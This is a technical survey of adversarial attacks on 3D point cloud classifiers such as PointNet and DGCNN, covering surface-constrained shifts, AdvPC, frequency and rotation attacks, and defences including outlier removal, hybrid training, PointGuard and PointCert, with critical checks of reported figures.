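Unlike the one-point attack (OPA), most later attacks can move every point, but they keep the shifts short or make neighbouring points move together so that no single point stands out. They almost always fool the network they were made for, but their success rates on other networks range from under 5% to over 70%.

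Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack moved most of the points in a cloud and let each one go in any direction. Later attacks differ mainly in what they hold fixed. Some preserve the object's surface or the distances between its points, while others look for changes that still fool the network after the cloud is altered again.

### Shifts that follow the surface

A point cloud contains only points, so an attacker who wants to preserve the object's surface has to estimate that surface first. For each point p, the attacker takes the nearest neighbours q and adds up the matrices (q − p)(q − p)ᵀ. The eigenvectors of the sum are three perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues measure how widely the neighbours spread along each one. The direction with the least spread is the normal, which points straight out of the surface. The other two span the tangent plane, which touches the surface at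 p. On a tabletop, the neighbours spread out in x and y but not in z, so the normal is the z direction.

Liu and Hu (2021), in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, move each point only along its normal:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ + δᵢuᵢ, with |δᵢ| < B

where uᵢ is the normal, δᵢ the length of the shift and B its limit. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, do the opposite and keep each point in its tangent plane.

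Suppose a tabletop lies at z = 0 and its points form a grid with gaps of 0.04. If the points move within the tangent plane, their spacing changes but the tabletop stays flat. If they all move up by 0.02 along the normal, it also stays flat. But if neighbouring points alternate between 0.02 up and 0.02 down, their heights differ by 0.04, and the tabletop becomes a series of 45-degree slopes.

Liu and Hu liken moving points along the surface normal to slightly enlarging or shrinking the object. This comparison holds only if neighbouring points move by similar amounts, which their formula doesn't require, so the surface looks smooth mainly because the shifts are short.

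Limiting the direction also makes each shift less effective. Suppose the network's lead for the true class falls by 3, 4 and 12 per unit as a point on the tabletop moves along x, y and z. With no limit on direction, the best shift lowers the lead by √(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13 per unit. A shift along the normal, z, lowers it by 12, while the best shift within the tangent plane, x and y, lowers it by only √(3² + 4²) = 5. Huang and colleagues call the tangent-plane value the point's sensitivity.

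### How well the surface attacks work

Liu and Hu tested their Imperceptible Transfer Attack (ITA) on 250 correctly classified ModelNet40 shapes. With B = 0.02, it produced the chosen wrong class every time on PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, Point Transformer and PointMLP. On PointNet, the perturbation's average l2 norm was 0.144, or about 0.0045 per point. The norm for Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack was about twice as large.

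With a limit of 0.01, ITA still succeeded on 93% of PointNet attacks, while GeoA, which penalises changes in the surface's curvature, succeeded on 79%. In this comparison, GeoA could move a point anywhere within a ball of radius B, which contains every position that ITA can reach. A perfect search would therefore do at least as well with GeoA's freedom, so ITA's restriction on direction seems to help by making good positions easier to find.

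The shape-invariant attack lowers the true class's lead over the other classes in 50 small steps. It ignores the part of the gradient along the surface normal, so each point moves within its tangent plane, and it recalculates these planes after each step. No coordinate can change by more than 0.16. As an untargeted attack, it succeeded on 99.8% of shapes against PointNet and 99.9% against DGCNN.

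Its Hausdorff distance on PointNet was 0.0204, but this is probably a squared distance. Huang and colleagues report 0.0431 for a second version of the attack, and the square root of that, 0.21, matches the value for their method (SI-Adv) in the earlier comparison with label-only attacks. If 0.0204 is also squared, the farthest point in the first version was about 0.14 from the original cloud. Every position on the tabletop in our example is within 0.03 of an original point, so a distance of 0.14 suggests that some points had left the surface.

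Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen where the surface curves strongly. If a point moves a distance t along the tangent plane of a sphere of radius R, it ends up √(R² + t²) − R above the surface. A shift of 0.1 leaves it 0.005 above a sphere of radius 1, but 0.04 above one of radius 0.1. At edges and corners, the neighbours also give a poor estimate of the normal. Huang and colleagues suggest taking more, smaller steps, which makes the attack slower.

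### Moving one point at a time

The second version of the shape-invariant attack is black-box. It needs the target network's class probabilities and a different network, the surrogate, whose gradients the attacker can calculate:

1. Calculate the sensitivity of every point on the surrogate, in this case DGCNN.
2. Take the most sensitive point and move it by 0.32 in its best tangent direction.
3. Ask the target network for its probabilities, and keep the move if the true class has become less likely. Try the opposite direction as well.
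4. Continue with the next point until the answer changes.

The attack succeeded on 99.9% of shapes against PointNet, using 30 queries on average, and on 95.8% against PointNet++, using 417. Each point takes one or two queries, so the attack tried at most about 30 points on an average PointNet shape. This makes it closer to attacks on a few points than to those that move the whole cloud. The shifts are also long. Moving a point sideways by 0.32 on a rod of radius 0.1 leaves it 0.24 from the surface.

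The attack relies on different networks being sensitive to the same points. Huang and colleagues report that the most sensitive 30% of points overlapped by 75.8% between any two networks and by 40.3% among any three. Random choice would give 30% and 9%. The two reported figures can't both be right, because if two sets each share 75.8% of a third set's points, all three must share at least 51.6%. Still, the sensitivity ranking was clearly useful. On PointNet++, the attack needed 417 queries with the ranking, while a method that changed coordinates without it needed 684.

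### Changes that survive an autoencoder

Without querying the target model, an attacker has to rely on transfer from a surrogate, and simple shifting attacks rarely transfer. *AdvPC*, by Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019), improves transfer with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the cloud from them. The autoencoder has learned what ordinary shapes look like, so it tends to remove unusual details, including many adversarial changes.

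Let F be the classifier, G the autoencoder and f a loss that falls as the wrong class gains on the others. AdvPC solves

minimise (1 − γ) f(F(P′)) + γ f(F(G(P′))), with no coordinate changing by more than ε

The first term makes the changed cloud fool the classifier, and the second makes the rebuilt cloud fool it too. With γ = 0, this is an ordinary attack. Hamdi and colleagues chose γ = 0.25 because larger values tended to lower the success rate on the surrogate.

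For example, AdvPC might change a toilet's point cloud so that the autoencoder rebuilds it as something like a chair. Hamdi and colleagues also tested two older attacks, but the autoencoder repaired those point clouds, and PointNet then recognised the object again. Changes that survive rebuilding depend less on the quirks of one classifier, so they are more likely to fool another.

With ε = 0.18, the untargeted success rates for clouds made on PointNet, in percent, were:

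| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 100 | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour attack (Tsai and colleagues) | 100 | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| AdvPC | 98.8 | 27.6 | 22.4 |

Hamdi and colleagues counted every misclassified cloud, including shapes the network already got wrong. DGCNN's error rate without an attack was 6.3%, so the first two attacks hardly transferred to it. AdvPC raised the error rate by about 16 percentage points. Increasing ε to 0.45 made little difference for clouds made on PointNet, so the distance limit wasn't holding back the transfer.

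### Low and high frequencies

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, change the broad shape of an object instead of its fine detail. To separate the two, they link each point to its nearest neighbours, with larger weights for closer ones. They then compute the matrix L = D − A, where A contains the weights and D is a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each point's weights. The eigenvectors of L are patterns over the points, from smooth (low frequency) to jagged (high frequency). The graph Fourier transform expresses the points' coordinates as a combination of these patterns.

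Three points in a row with equal weights have the patterns (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). The first is constant, the second is a steady slope and the third is a zigzag. If the heights of the points are 0, 0.03 and 0, then

(0, 0.03, 0) = 0.01 × (1, 1, 1) − 0.01 × (1, −2, 1)

Keeping only the two smoothest patterns removes the bump and leaves all three points at a height of 0.01.

In a cloud of 1,024 points, the attack treats the 100 smoothest patterns as the low-frequency part. This part contains most of what a classifier needs. On the training shapes, PointNet classified 96.5% correctly from it alone, compared with 99.8% from the full clouds. The attack, called AOF, changes the low-frequency part and requires both the full cloud and its smooth version to fool the network. (The printed loss has the true and the wrong class the wrong way round, so minimising it would strengthen the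 correct answer.)

With the same limit of 0.18 per coordinate, the untargeted success rates, in percent, were:

| Made on | Tested on | Xiang and colleagues | AdvPC | AOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | PointNet++ | 5.0 | 30.4 | 57.2 |
| PointNet | DGCNN | 4.2 | 14.8 | 29.4 |
| DGCNN | PointNet | 0.9 | 7.4 | 14.0 |
| DGCNN | PointNet++ | 6.6 | 60.0 | 69.6 |

Transfer was lowest when AOF used all 1,024 patterns, which supports the idea that jagged changes tend to exploit one network. Transfer also fell when AOF used too few patterns.

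Success rates also depend on how the target was trained. Liu and colleagues trained a second set of networks on randomly scaled, rotated, shifted and jittered shapes, some with points missing. AOF clouds made on the original DGCNN were 34% less successful against the second PointNet and 64% less successful against the second DGCNN.

Changing the low frequencies makes an attack easier to transfer but harder to hide. According to research described by Naderi and Bajić, low-frequency changes significantly alter an object's shape. *Point Cloud Attacks in Graph Spectral Domain* (2022) therefore restricts the changes mainly to high frequencies. Liu and colleagues also plan to explore high frequencies to make attacks less noticeable. An attacker may have to choose between bending the whole object slightly, which transfers better, and adding fine roughness, which is less visible.

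*Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) presents an attack meant to transfer to other models and resist defences. It changes the object's medial axis, a kind of internal skeleton made up of the centres and radii of the largest balls that fit inside the shape. Enlarging one ball pushes out a patch of the surface, so neighbouring points move together. The paper also describes ANF, which uses only some of the surrogate network's parameters so that the attack depends less on that network.

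Work on less visible changes has continued too. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (2024) cites two attacks published in 2025, one that takes account of edges and one that uses barycentric coordinates, which give a point's position relative to the corners of a cell.

### Training the attack against distortions

Liu and Hu's attack also has a separate method for improving transfer. They place a small network T in front of the surrogate and train it to undo the attack. The attack then has to find a change that works despite T:

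1. Search for shifts that fool the surrogate both with and without T.
2. Train T to restore the right answer for the attacked cloud, while keeping the clean cloud recognisable and limiting how far T moves the points.
3. Repeat both steps ten times, then fix T and make the final adversarial cloud with T in place.

The trained T mostly translated, rotated and sheared the clouds. For clouds made on PointNet, the success rates, in percent, were:

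| Attack | PointNet++, without T | PointNet++, with T | DGCNN, without T | DGCNN, with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.0 | 38.3 | 0.6 | 34.5 |
| GeoA | 11.6 | 49.3 | 2.6 | 40.8 |
| ITA | 14.6 | 54.6 | 4.4 | 42.2 |

Adding T raised every success rate in the table by more than 33 percentage points, while using ITA instead of GeoA added at most about five. Randomly distorting individual points raised ITA's rate on PointNet++ to 38.4%, a smaller gain than a trained T gave. DGCNN was a better surrogate than PointNet. ITA clouds made on DGCNN with T fooled PointNet++ 76.7% of the time and Point Transformer 73.5%.

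Liu and Hu argue that preserving an object's geometry also improves transfer, because other networks can't distinguish the changed cloud from the original. But a network that can't distinguish the two should give both the same, correct label, so the attack would fail. AOF also transfers better than AdvPC by bending the object, which makes a general link between invisibility and transfer even less likely.

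### Rotating the whole object

An isometry, such as a rotation or a reflection, preserves the distance between every pair of points, so it can move every point a long way without changing the object's shape. For example, rotating an object by 30 degrees can move a point at a distance of 1 from the centre by about 0.52.

*On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) searches for rotations that fool a classifier. A rotation needs only three angles, so the method divides the possible combinations into 64 regions and uses Thompson sampling to choose between them. It keeps a probability distribution over each region's success rate, based on past tries. At each step, it draws a random value from each distribution, tries a rotation from the region with the highest value and updates that region's distribution. Regions that have worked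 before get more tries, but the method still sometimes tries the others.

The search only needs to know whether the network's answer is still correct. The success rates on ModelNet40, in percent, were:

| Network | One try | Up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 92.7 | 98.3 |
| PointNet++ | 83.7 | 95.7 |
| DGCNN | 79.6 | 97.3 |

A single try usually worked, so the networks evidently hadn't learned to recognise tilted objects. Zhao and colleagues had trained them only on shapes rotated randomly around the vertical axis. This weakness matters in practice, since a traffic cone can fall over without an attack, but it differs from sensitivity to tiny changes. The search fooled PointNet on 69.5% of shapes when angles were limited to about 11 degrees, but on only 5.5% when they were limited to 2.8 degrees.

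The abstract reports a success rate of over 95% within 2.8 degrees. That figure belongs to a second, white-box attack, which starts with a rotation and then uses gradients to distort the shape. It multiplies the coordinates by a matrix A and minimises

σ(AᵀA − I) + λ × (loss for the target class)

where I is the identity matrix and σ gives the largest relative change in any squared length. For a pure rotation, σ is zero. In the 2.8-degree test, σ averaged 0.356 over the shapes that needed distortion, which means that a length could grow by up to 16% or shrink by up to 20%. In the most extreme case, the object became nearly twice as long in one direction. Most of the successes within 2.8 degrees therefore came from stretching or squashing the object. *ART-Point* (2022) makes the same criticism and uses gradients to adjust only the three angles, which guarantees a pure rotation.

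The second attack also has high transfer rates, but using PointNet as a surrogate added very little to them. Clouds made on PointNet fooled PointNet++ 86.6% of the time and DGCNN 80.6%, while a single try at rotating the object already fooled these networks 83.7% and 79.6% of the time.

Training on random rotations around all three axes helps defend against rotation attacks but lowers accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues rotated every training shape this way, PointNet's average accuracy fell to 69.5%. Rotating only 10% to 30% of them kept accuracy at about 90%, but the rotation search still succeeded about 80% of the time.

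### Generating the adversarial cloud in one pass

The attacks above search for a new change for each shape. *LG-GAN* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a generator that takes a cloud and a target class and outputs an adversarial cloud. The generator extracts features at four levels of detail, combines them with the target class and calculates new coordinates for all 2,048 points. Training rewards the generator when the classifier assigns its output to the target class and penalises distance from the original cloud. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real clouds from generated ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic shapes.

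Once trained, LG-GAN was about 100 times as fast as Xiang and colleagues' method, which took around 41 seconds per cloud. Training took about eight hours, so it saves time only if the attacker needs more than about 700 clouds. LG-GAN's changes were somewhat more visible. Its clouds made to fool PointNet also fooled PointNet++ 11.6% of the time and DGCNN 14.5% of the time, compared with 0% on both for Xiang and colleagues' method.

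### Printed objects and meshes

To turn an adversarial cloud into a physical attack, an attacker has to convert the points into a closed surface, print it and scan it. A lone point in mid-air can't be printed. The scanner samples new points from the printed surface, so the attack works only if the network misclassifies those new points.

Tsai and colleagues designed a loss that, according to Hamdi and colleagues, makes the changed shape smooth enough to print. It penalises points that are far from their nearest neighbours. In a cloud with gaps of 0.04, a single point 0.2 above the surface is at least five times as far from its neighbours as usual. A surface that rises by 0.02 from one point to the next reaches the same height after ten points with gaps of only about 0.045, so the penalty is lower for a smooth bump than for an outlier.

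*3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (2021) introduced an attack that changes the mesh, the network of flat faces that describes the object's surface, so no surface has to be reconstructed from shifted points. Liu and colleagues say that this works much better in the real world because less of the change is lost in printing and scanning, and they consider GeoA and the attack by Tsai and colleagues less effective there. The comparison gives no success rates for printed objects. It also isn't independent, since Liu and the three colleagues all worked on the mesh attack too.

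### Comparing the families

These attacks measure their changes in different ways. The distances in the table are for PointNet on ModelNet40 where a single value is available.

| Family | What changes | Number of points | Access needed | Distance or limit reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-point attack | Position of one point | 1 | Gradients | Hausdorff 0.845 |
| Minimal attack | Positions of a few points | 36 on average | Gradients | Hausdorff 0.0188 |
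| Scattered addition | New points | 51 or more added | Gradients | One-way Chamfer or Hausdorff, squared |
| Removal by saliency | Missing points | 100 or 200 removed | Gradients | Number of points only |
| Normal shifts (ITA) | Height above the surface | Up to all 1,024 | Gradients | At most 0.02 per point |
| Tangent shifts | Position along the surface | Up to all 1,024 | Gradients | Hausdorff 0.0204, probably squared |
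| Tangent shifts with queries | Position along the surface | At most about 30 on average | Class probabilities and a surrogate | Hausdorff 0.0431, probably squared |
| AdvPC | Positions that survive rebuilding | Up to all 1,024 | Gradients and an autoencoder | At most 0.18 per coordinate |
| Low frequencies (AOF) | Broad shape | Up to all 1,024 | Gradients | At most 0.18 per coordinate |
| Rotation | Orientation | All 2,048 | Predicted class | Range of angles |
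| LG-GAN | Whole cloud | All 2,048 | Gradients during training | l2 and Chamfer |

ITA moves each point by at most 0.02 along one direction, while AdvPC can change each coordinate by up to 0.18 and so move a point up to 0.31 diagonally. Their transfer rates were therefore measured with changes of very different sizes.

Liu and Hu's distance table also doesn't match their formulas. The formulas square the distances, but the Hausdorff distance of 0.0052 for ITA on PointNet can't be squared, because no point moves more than 0.02, and 0.02 squared is only 0.0004. The row for Xiang and colleagues seems to mix two attacks. It gives the l2 norm of their shifting attack, but Liu and Hu say they compared against the attack that adds points.

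Studies also define success differently. Hamdi and colleagues include shapes the network already misclassified, while Liu and colleagues exclude them. Liu and Hu aim for a chosen class but define success as fooling the network, so their transfer rates probably include any wrong answer. When Liu and colleagues counted only the chosen class as a success, AOF clouds made on DGCNN succeeded only 2.4% to 3.5% of the time on other networks.

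Even the same attack can give very different results. Hamdi and colleagues measured a success rate of 14.0% for the nearest-neighbour attack when clouds made on DGCNN were tested on PointNet++. Liu and colleagues measured 35.4% with the same limit and way of counting, but they used the whole ModelNet40 test set instead of 250 shapes from ten classes, and they trained their own networks. A difference of 20 percentage points between two papers may therefore come from the shapes and networks rather than the attack.

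## Which defences stop attacks on a few points, and which can be proved to?

A simple outlier filter detects nearly every example from the one-point attack (OPA), because the moved point lies far from the rest of the cloud. Filters are much weaker against attacks that move points only a short distance, and attackers who know about a filter can design attacks to evade it. Certified defences, which come with a proof, classify many small parts of a cloud and take a majority vote, so a few changed points can affect only a few votes. One such defence, PointCert, guarantees the right answer for 79% of ModelNet40 shapes even if an attacker changes 50 of about 10,000 points in any way.

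### Statistical outlier removal

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes points that are unusually far from their neighbours. For each point pᵢ, it calculates the mean distance to the k nearest points q₁ to qₖ:

dᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ ‖pᵢ − qⱼ‖

It then calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these distances over the whole cloud, and deletes point i if

dᵢ > μ + ασ

In their benchmark, Ji and colleagues use k = 2 and α = 1.1.

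In a cloud of 1,024 points whose distances dᵢ have mean μ = 0.04 and standard deviation σ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.04 + 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.051. If an attacker moves one point about 0.85 away from its nearest neighbours, as OPA does on average with PointNet, μ rises to 0.041 and σ to 0.027. This raises the threshold to 0.071, but the moved point's distance is still twelve times that.

A lone distant point is the easiest case for this filter, and moving it even further doesn't help the attacker. A point at a large distance D adds about D/1,024 to the mean and D/32 to the standard deviation, so the threshold rises by only about 3.5% of D.

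Two or three points are harder to filter out. One point at a distance of 16.1, the average for OPA on PointNet++, raises the threshold to about 0.61, so a second point 0.5 from the object would survive. Running the filter again would remove it. A group of three points can survive any number of runs if k is 2, because each has two close neighbours. In a pure max-pooling network, three points in the same place have the same effect as one, so an attacker could move three non-critical points to a position where one would be enough. The attacker needs k + 1 points to do this, so a larger k makes it harder. These examples follow from the formula, not from an experiment.

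### How well a filter detects OPA and CTA

Tan and Kotthaus tested a simple outlier filter on OPA and on their Critical Traversal Attack (CTA), which moves more points when one isn't enough:

| Attack | Examples flagged (%) | Moved points found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OPA | 98.6 | 100 |
| CTA | 99.2 | 45.6 |

They conclude that neither attack is a serious threat to existing networks. This is convincing for OPA, because 1,023 original points remain after the filter deletes the moved point, and losing a single point rarely changes the predicted class.

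The filter flagged almost every CTA example but missed more than half of the moved points, perhaps because some had moved only a short way. A system that deletes the flagged points and classifies the rest could therefore still get the wrong answer, and Tan and Kotthaus don't report how often that happens.

They also don't report how often the filter flags unmodified shapes, and a filter that flagged everything would score 100%. With α = 1.1, about 14% of the points in a clean cloud would exceed the threshold if the distances were normally distributed. Deleting those points does little harm, since SOR lowered PointNet's accuracy on clean shapes only from 87.6% to 87.0% in the benchmark. But a system that raises an alarm whenever a point exceeds the threshold would need a much higher α.

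### Attacks designed to get past the filter

An attacker can avoid the filter by keeping every shift short, but then usually has to move more points. The minimal attack of Kim and colleagues moved 36 points on average, and the average moved point was only about 0.0044 from the object. In the example above, this would raise a point's mean distance to its neighbours from 0.04 to about 0.0402, far below the threshold, so the filter would miss most of the changes. The two-point attack of Tang and colleagues is borderline, because its average Hausdorff distance of 0.061 is only slightly above the threshold of 0.051.

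Other attackers take the filter into account directly. Naderi and Bajić describe the Joint Gradient Based Attack of Ma and colleagues as a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) designed to defeat SOR. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) reports that the attack has high success rates on several classifiers even when they use DUP-Net, a defence that combines SOR with a second network.

More recent attacks are also designed to survive filtering. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* tested its attack against random point removal, SOR, two restoration methods and adversarial training. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) reports strong results against SOR and random removal, but only on chairs.

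None of these attacks seems to be limited to one or a few points. PGD normally moves the whole cloud, the medial-axis attack limits the distance, and the diffusion attack generates a new cloud. They show that SOR fails against an informed attacker who can change the whole cloud. How well an informed attacker would do with one point is still unknown, and SOR leaves that attacker very little room.

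### Random removal and random seeds

Another defence, simple random sampling (SRS), deletes points at random before classification, usually 500 of them. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) predicted that random removal would help little, but the diffusion study found that it significantly lowered the success rates of earlier attacks.

Random removal is a poor defence against an attack that moves a single point. If removal leaves 524 of 1,024 points, the moved point is among them 51% of the time. Removal works better against an attack that needs several moved points at once. If the attack needs ten, the chance that all ten remain is about 0.1%.

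PointNet++ and PointMLP already contain a random step, because they start choosing group centres from a random point. This is why only 9.4% of OPA's examples on PointNet++ and 17.8% on PointMLP still worked when Tan and Kotthaus changed the random seed in a test with five seeds. PointNet and DGCNN don't have this step, so their outputs stayed the same.

Tan and Kotthaus suggest that a new seed makes the network sample neighbouring or irrelevant points instead of the original ones. This can't be the full explanation for PointNet++, which always picks the farthest remaining point next and so will choose a point 16 units from the object with every seed. Small differences in the other centres may change the answer back, since most of OPA's examples are probably only just across the class boundary.

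The test shows that OPA's examples are fragile, but the attacker did not try to handle different seeds. An attacker who expects a random seed can average the gradients over many seeds and look for a position that works with most of them. The 9.4% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how well an informed attacker would do.

### Restoring the shape and retraining the network

Deleting points leaves gaps, so some defences try to rebuild the surface. DUP-Net applies SOR and then adds points with an upsampling network, PU-Net. IF-Defense also starts with outlier removal, then adjusts the remaining points to fit a surface predicted by a neural network. Ji and colleagues use a version with ConvONet, a network trained on clean shapes to predict which positions in space belong to an object.

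Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of cleaning up its input. *Beyond Defenses* (2026) explains that training on adversarial examples encourages smoother decision boundaries and makes the network less sensitive to small geometric changes. This may not help against a single point far outside the object.

Ji and colleagues extended this idea to hybrid training, which uses three types of attack. They divided the training shapes of each class equally between adding 200 points, removing 300 points and shifting points with PGD. They also combined hybrid training with SOR and ConvONet. For PointNet, the accuracies in percent were:

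| Defence | No attack | 100 points added | 200 points removed | Shifts (PGD) | Shifts along the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 71.8 | 59.6 | 34.3 | 31.4 |
| SOR | 87.0 | 86.1 | 57.9 | 42.1 | 63.2 |
| IF-Defense | 85.3 | 85.4 | 65.2 | 44.9 | 68.6 |
| Hybrid training | 88.6 | 83.4 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 53.1 |
| Combined defence | 87.4 | 87.3 | 80.8 | 76.7 | 76.3 |

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) almost completely undid the addition attack, because added points tend to lie off the surface. It didn't help against the removal attack, which leaves no outliers to find, and the filter deleted even more of the object. IF-Defense did somewhat better against removal because it can fill holes.

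Hybrid training included the addition, removal and PGD attacks from the table, so its high scores on them are less impressive. It did worse than SOR against shifts along the surface, which were not used in training. Combining it with the other two defences raised accuracy on this attack by 23 percentage points. Ji and colleagues found that hybrid training with SOR alone was almost as good as the full combination, but that hybrid training needs much more computation than ordinary training.

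For four of the other seven networks in the benchmark, the accuracies for hybrid training and IF-Defense are identical to two decimals under two different attacks. This is almost certainly a copying error, so averages over all eight networks aren't reliable. A shorter table in the paper also lists 76.26% for hybrid training against shifts along the surface, but the full results list that figure for the combined defence.

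### When the attacker knows the defence

Ji and colleagues made all their attacks on a separate PointNet, which assumes that the attacker doesn't know which defence is in use. This is realistic for some systems, but the results measure how well a defence handles attacks made for another network. An attacker who knows the defence can take it into account when searching for an attack.

*PointCert* says that Sun and colleagues used knowledge of the defences to design adaptive attacks that had a 100% success rate against defences based on adversarial training. The two defences it cites are in fact DUP-Net, which filters and upsamples the point cloud, and a network by Dong and colleagues that uses self-attention to ignore adversarial features.

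More recent defences focus more on attacks not used in training. *3D-ANC* argues that earlier methods generalise poorly to such attacks, and trains the network to keep the classes further apart in its features. *APC* (2026) introduces a small module that shifts each point of an incoming cloud to cancel out the attack. It trains the module on several types of attack and reports robustness against both these and new ones.

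Robustness to new attacks is useful, but the attacker in such a test may still know nothing about the defence. Someone with access to APC's module could compute gradients through it and look for a change that survives the correction. AdvPC used the same approach to find changes that survive an autoencoder. A defence needs to pass this kind of test before we can infer much from its accuracy about how well it would resist a determined attacker.

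### PointGuard

Certified defences avoid this arms race because their guarantees hold for every possible attack within a stated limit. PointGuard's limit is the number of changed points, however far they move. It works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random subsamples from the cloud, each with k = 16 different points.
2. Classify each subsample separately.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

If a cloud has 1,024 points, each one has a 16/1,024 chance, or about 1.56%, of being in a given subsample. An attacker who shifts one point can change only the votes of the subsamples that contain it. In the worst case, all of those votes switch from the correct class to the runner-up.

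Let p₁ be the correct class's share of the votes and p₂ the runner-up's share. The correct class still wins if

p₁ − 0.0156 > p₂ + 0.0156

which means that it needs a lead of more than 3.125 percentage points. If "chair" gets 60% of the votes and "sofa" gets 25%, no shift of a single point can change the answer.

For r shifted points, the share of subsamples containing at least one of them is

δ = 1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k)

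where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. The guarantee holds if p₁ − p₂ > 2δ. With a lead of 35 percentage points, the chair is safe against shifts of up to 12 points.

Adding or removing points requires a smaller lead. When an attacker removes a point, the subsamples that contained it disappear, so the correct class may lose votes but the runner-up doesn't gain any. When an attacker adds a point, there are new subsamples that may vote for the runner-up, but all the original ones are still possible. For a cloud of 1,024 points and k = 16, the lead must exceed the following values, in percentage points:

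| Changed points | Shifted | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 29.3 | 17.0 | 14.6 |
| 30 | 76.2 | 59.3 | 38.1 |

No lead can be larger than 100 percentage points, so PointGuard can't guarantee anything beyond 43 shifted points in a cloud of this size.

There are more than 10³⁴ possible subsamples, too many to classify in practice. PointGuard therefore estimates the vote shares from its 10,000 subsamples, using a cautious lower limit for p₁ and upper limit for p₂. It gives no answer if the lower limit isn't above the upper one. This makes the guarantee probabilistic, with at most a 0.01% chance of error per cloud at the default setting.

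### What PointGuard can guarantee

Liu and colleagues measure certified accuracy, the share of test shapes that the defence is guaranteed to classify correctly for up to a stated number of changes. No attack within that limit can push accuracy below this value, whereas the accuracy found in an ordinary test might fall further under a better attack.

On ModelNet40 clouds of 2,048 points, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 69.7% for 30 shifted points. An undefended PointNet scored 0% under an actual attack of the same size. At this cloud size, a guarantee for 30 shifted points requires a lead of about 42 percentage points, so nearly 70% of the shapes had at least that lead.

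For removal, Liu and colleagues compare PointGuard's guarantees with published results for DUP-Net under one particular attack:

| Points removed | PointGuard, certified accuracy (%) | DUP-Net, accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| 100 | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| 150 | 53.5 | 57.7 |

DUP-Net leads by only three or four percentage points, and a stronger attack could reduce its accuracy. PointGuard's figures already account for the strongest possible removal attack.

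The guarantee comes with lower accuracy on clean shapes, because 16 points are often too few to recognise an object. Liu and colleagues say that PointGuard is slightly less accurate than an undefended network when there is no attack, but they show its accuracy only in a graph. It must be at least 73.4%, the share of shapes with a guarantee for 50 removals, since those shapes are also classified correctly without an attack. Training the network on subsamples raised the certified accuracy substantially. Larger subsamples improve accuracy on clean shapes, but each changed point then appears in more of them.

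### PointCert

PointCert replaces the random subsamples with parts that don't overlap. It writes each point's coordinates as text and uses MD5, a standard hash function, to turn the text into a large number. It then divides that number by 400, and the remainder determines which of 400 parts the point belongs to. A ModelNet40 cloud of 10,000 points has about 25 points in each part. PointCert classifies every non-empty part and returns the class with the most votes, breaking ties in a fixed order.

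Adding or removing a point affects only one part. Shifting a point can affect two, because its new coordinates may place it in a different part. If the winning class has M₁ votes and the runner-up has M₂, and we ignore ties, the number of changes PointCert can withstand is

t = ⌊(M₁ − M₂)/(2τ)⌋

where τ is 1 for additions and removals and 2 for shifts, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 300 votes against 90, the result is 105 additions or removals, or 52 shifts. This guarantee has no probability of error because the division into parts isn't random.

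An attacker can choose coordinates that put a point in a particular part, but the guarantee still holds because it already assumes that every changed point affects the part or parts most useful to the attacker.

The certified accuracy of 79% covers any combination of 50 additions, removals and shifts. For each certified shape, the correct class must have led by at least 200 of the 400 votes. Accuracy without an attack must also be at least 79%, so it is at most about ten percentage points below the 89.2% reported for the full PointNet. Dividing the cloud into fewer parts improves accuracy on clean shapes but weakens the guarantee.

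Zhang and colleagues report 0% for PointGuard in the same test, but this depends heavily on their settings. They used subsamples of 256 of the 10,000 points so that both defences would have similar accuracy without an attack. At that size, PointGuard can't certify more than 26 shifts even if it assigns every subsample to the same class, so the score for 50 changes had to be 0%. Smaller subsamples would allow guarantees for more points, but Zhang and colleagues found that very small ones made PointGuard much less accurate on clean shapes.

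PointCert is also faster than PointGuard. It needs at most 400 classifications and takes less than 0.51 seconds per cloud, whereas PointGuard uses 10,000 classifications by default. *Risk-optimized Outlier Removal for Robust 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) lists heavy computation as a drawback of certified methods.

Zhang and colleagues also tested both defences against attackers who knew how they worked. To add a point, the attacker looked for the position that most increased the average loss over all the parts or subsamples, with no limit on the coordinates. PointCert was more accurate than PointGuard under most of these attacks. It was not when the attacker removed thousands of points, which left PointCert's parts nearly empty, while PointGuard could still draw full subsamples.

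### Limits of a guarantee on the number of points

Both guarantees assume that the other points stay where they were. If a system rescales the cloud before the defence divides it up, moving one point far away changes the coordinates of nearly all the others, and the guarantees no longer apply. Dividing the cloud first and rescaling each part separately avoids this. The proofs still hold because they allow any classifier, including one that rescales its own input.

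The guarantees easily cover the single point that OPA moves and the average of 13 points that CTA needed against PointMLP. They don't cover attacks that shift the whole cloud by small amounts, or LiDAR spoofing with thousands of false points.

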